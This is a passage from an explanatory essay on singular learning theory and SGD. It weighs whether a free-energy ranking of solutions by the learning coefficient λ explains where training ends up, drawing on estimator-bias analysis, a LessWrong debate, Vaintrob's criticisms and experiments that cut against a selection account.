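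Lower λ estimates at larger step sizes fit the selection reading well. They would be expected if the stability limit excludes sharp regions and the remaining regions have lower λ. But the limit applies only to sharpness, so this explanation also requires that sharp solutions tend to have higher λ in real landscapes, which the theory does not imply.

An error in the estimator could produce the same pattern. The previous section's formula for the sampler's bias gives an estimated λ of 0.51 at (1, 1) and 0.56 at (3, ⅓), instead of ½, with 50,000 data points and a step size of 10⁻⁵. Summed over the many directions of a large network, this bias could lower the estimates whenever a larger learning rate leads to a flatter solution.

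*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes how a suitable preconditioner in the sampler keeps the estimate unchanged when one rescales the weights around a ReLU unit, the operation that turns (1, 1) into (3, ⅓). On ReLU networks small enough for both methods, the minibatch estimator also agreed almost exactly with a slower one that uses the full gradient. Repeating the ResNet18 comparison with a rescaling-invariant estimator would remove the part of the effect that comes from this symmetry.

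The pattern is not universal either. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, Hennick and De Baerdemacker found little correlation between λ and the learning rate, while *d*ₛ, their measure of how fast SGD spreads, did vary with it. λ varied with batch size, which they attribute to the estimator. Averaged over many settings, Adam's solutions had a much lower estimated λ than SGD's (3.1 against 12.5) but also a lower test accuracy (90.4% against 94.1%). This comparison is weak evidence about either optimizer, because the spread of λ was at least as large as the averages and the runs were not matched on training loss. It is still a reason not to treat a lower λ as a better solution when the optimizers differ.

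### What the two sides claim

Researchers who work on singular learning theory usually claim less than the strong geometry-first account does. Murfet told Filan that whether sudden shifts in the posterior occur at all depends on lower-order terms that the theory leaves out, so experiments have to settle the question. He pointed to transformers with about three million parameters, whose training falls into four or five stages that are mostly not visible in the loss curve. He was not certain that the idea applies to very large models.

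The central disagreement came up in a 2026 LessWrong discussion under the post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The post expresses doubt that any theory yet explains why SGD generalizes on networks with more parameters than data points. A reader asked whether singular learning theory already does, reasoning that simple solutions fill more volume and so should be easier for SGD to find.

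One commenter who works on the theory said it shows that Bayesian learning with very large models need not generalize badly, but doesn't explain why SGD generalizes. The commenter expects the posterior probabilities of regions to govern the statistics of SGD runs "to a significant degree", but says this has yet to be shown. Another commenter, Lucius, objected that the theory covers only a special case of Bayesian learning. In his view, it explains why neural networks strongly favor some solutions, but not why those solutions are good.

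A third participant criticized the ranking itself. The formula *nL* + λ log *n* becomes accurate as data accumulate for a fixed model, but the puzzle about generalization concerns large models with relatively little data. This participant guessed that networks usually start to generalize at dataset sizes where the omitted terms are still larger than the ones the formula keeps. The commenter who works on the theory replied that physicists routinely use such expansions successfully and that only experiments can establish where they hold. The critic answered that one can also estimate the size of the omitted terms or solve particular cases.

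Both views have some merit. In the small network of Chen and colleagues, the omitted terms delayed the shift from pentagon to hexagon by at least a third but did not reverse the order of events. That network has only a few parameters, and the omitted terms could be far larger in a network with millions.

Dmitry Vaintrob develops the criticism further in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts that the theory is correct in the limit of infinite data. His first objection is that the error at finite data can grow exponentially with some power of the number of parameters, though he grants that worst-case bounds like this are often too pessimistic in practice.

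His other objection is that λ depends on exact flatness. For the opening section's loss *c*²*w*² + *w*⁴, λ is ½ in the limit, but the volume behaves as though λ were ¼ until the loss is very low. Real networks approximate their targets imperfectly, so an idealized model with λ = ¼ may describe their behavior at realistic dataset sizes, even though the infinite-data theorem gives ½.

Vaintrob gives two examples where he thinks the theory's predictions fail. In modular addition with a squared-error loss, a calculation for networks with many hidden units predicts the posterior well. It treats each unit's weights as a random draw from one fixed distribution, and to first order the free energy comes from this randomness rather than from the volume around any one singular point. In the second example, a network approximates a matrix by the product of two smaller ones. The singular values of real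 weight matrices decline gradually, so any cut-off between "zero" and "non-zero" directions is arbitrary. He argues that the theory's formula then gives the wrong growth of the free energy, though he only sketches the calculation.

These objections concern the formula for the ranking more than the idea of a ranking. Vaintrob works within a Bayesian picture and thinks it is informative to measure the average rise in loss around a solution, the quantity behind the LLC estimate, even where the result does not approximate λ. If he is right, the estimated λ in the grokking experiments of Cullen and colleagues, which also used modular addition, could track generalization without confirming the theory's explanation of it. His criticism would not apply to an account based on the actual volume at the actual loss level, but that account would lack the simple formula that makes the ranking calculable.

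### Can selection explain any result?

For nearly any method, some *s* makes *P*(*R*) ∝ *s*(*R*) *e*^(−*F*(*R*)) true, so someone who chooses *s* after seeing the results can always say that the method selected among ranked regions. For example, the hexagon was missing from Chen and colleagues' results even though the free energy strongly favored it, but one can always reply that it was hard to reach.

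The claim becomes testable if *s* is calculated from the loss and the optimizer's settings, without using the endpoints. The stability limits provide such a calculation, with *s* equal to 1 where a method can stay and 0 where it cannot. This version predicts that runs leave the regions where *s* is 0 and settle in the remaining regions in proportion to *e*^(−*F*). The hand-over experiments support the first prediction, but several findings contradict the second.

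- **The least-squares problem of Wilson and colleagues.** Gradient descent and the adaptive methods end at solutions that tie on sharpness, volume and λ, so neither the limit nor the ranking can explain why each method reaches its own.
- **Catapults in the two-layer model.** Runs that leave the sharp region end where almost none of the remaining posterior weight lies. Since λ is tied in this model, the finding counts only against a ranking by volume.
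- **The two axes of *w*₁²*w*₂⁴.** λ differs, the limit allows nearly all of both axes, and 39% of runs still end on the axis with higher λ. The share of runs there does not depend on the number of data points, while the posterior share keeps falling, so *s* would have to grow with *n*.
- **Teacher and student networks.** Sandbrink and colleagues changed how often students reached the best-ranked solution by changing the relative learning rates of different parameters, which leaves the ranking as it was.
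- **Two-stage learning-rate schedules.** The initial rate affected how well Sadrtdinov and colleagues' networks generalized, even when the limit at the end of training was the same.

A supporter of the selection reading can widen *s* to include how many starting points lead to each region and how long it takes to get there. That would accommodate the whole list, but *s* would then include nearly everything the dynamics-first account covers. The free energy would still matter only if it improved a forecast that already uses *s*. In the two-axis example without noise, it adds nothing, because the starting point determines the endpoint exactly. With noise it matters again, but only over times that grow with the amount of data the posterior represents.

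The answer therefore depends on whether real training is noisy enough and long enough to move networks between regions after the first few thousand steps. Frankle and colleagues' forked runs suggest that it often is not, since copies of a CIFAR-10 network stayed in one connected region when they were split after 3% of training. Within such a region, noise can still favor wide parts over narrow ones, as when networks drifted back to the endpoints of Di Carlo and colleagues' paths.

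The sampling experiments on binary networks raise a different kind of problem for the geometry-first account. The trained networks were more accurate than typical random ones, and a limit of the form 2/η can't exclude the typical ones, because the landscape has no curvature. A ranking by volume would hold only if *s* favored the more accurate networks strongly enough to outweigh their smaller volume, and no one has derived a factor that large from the training method.
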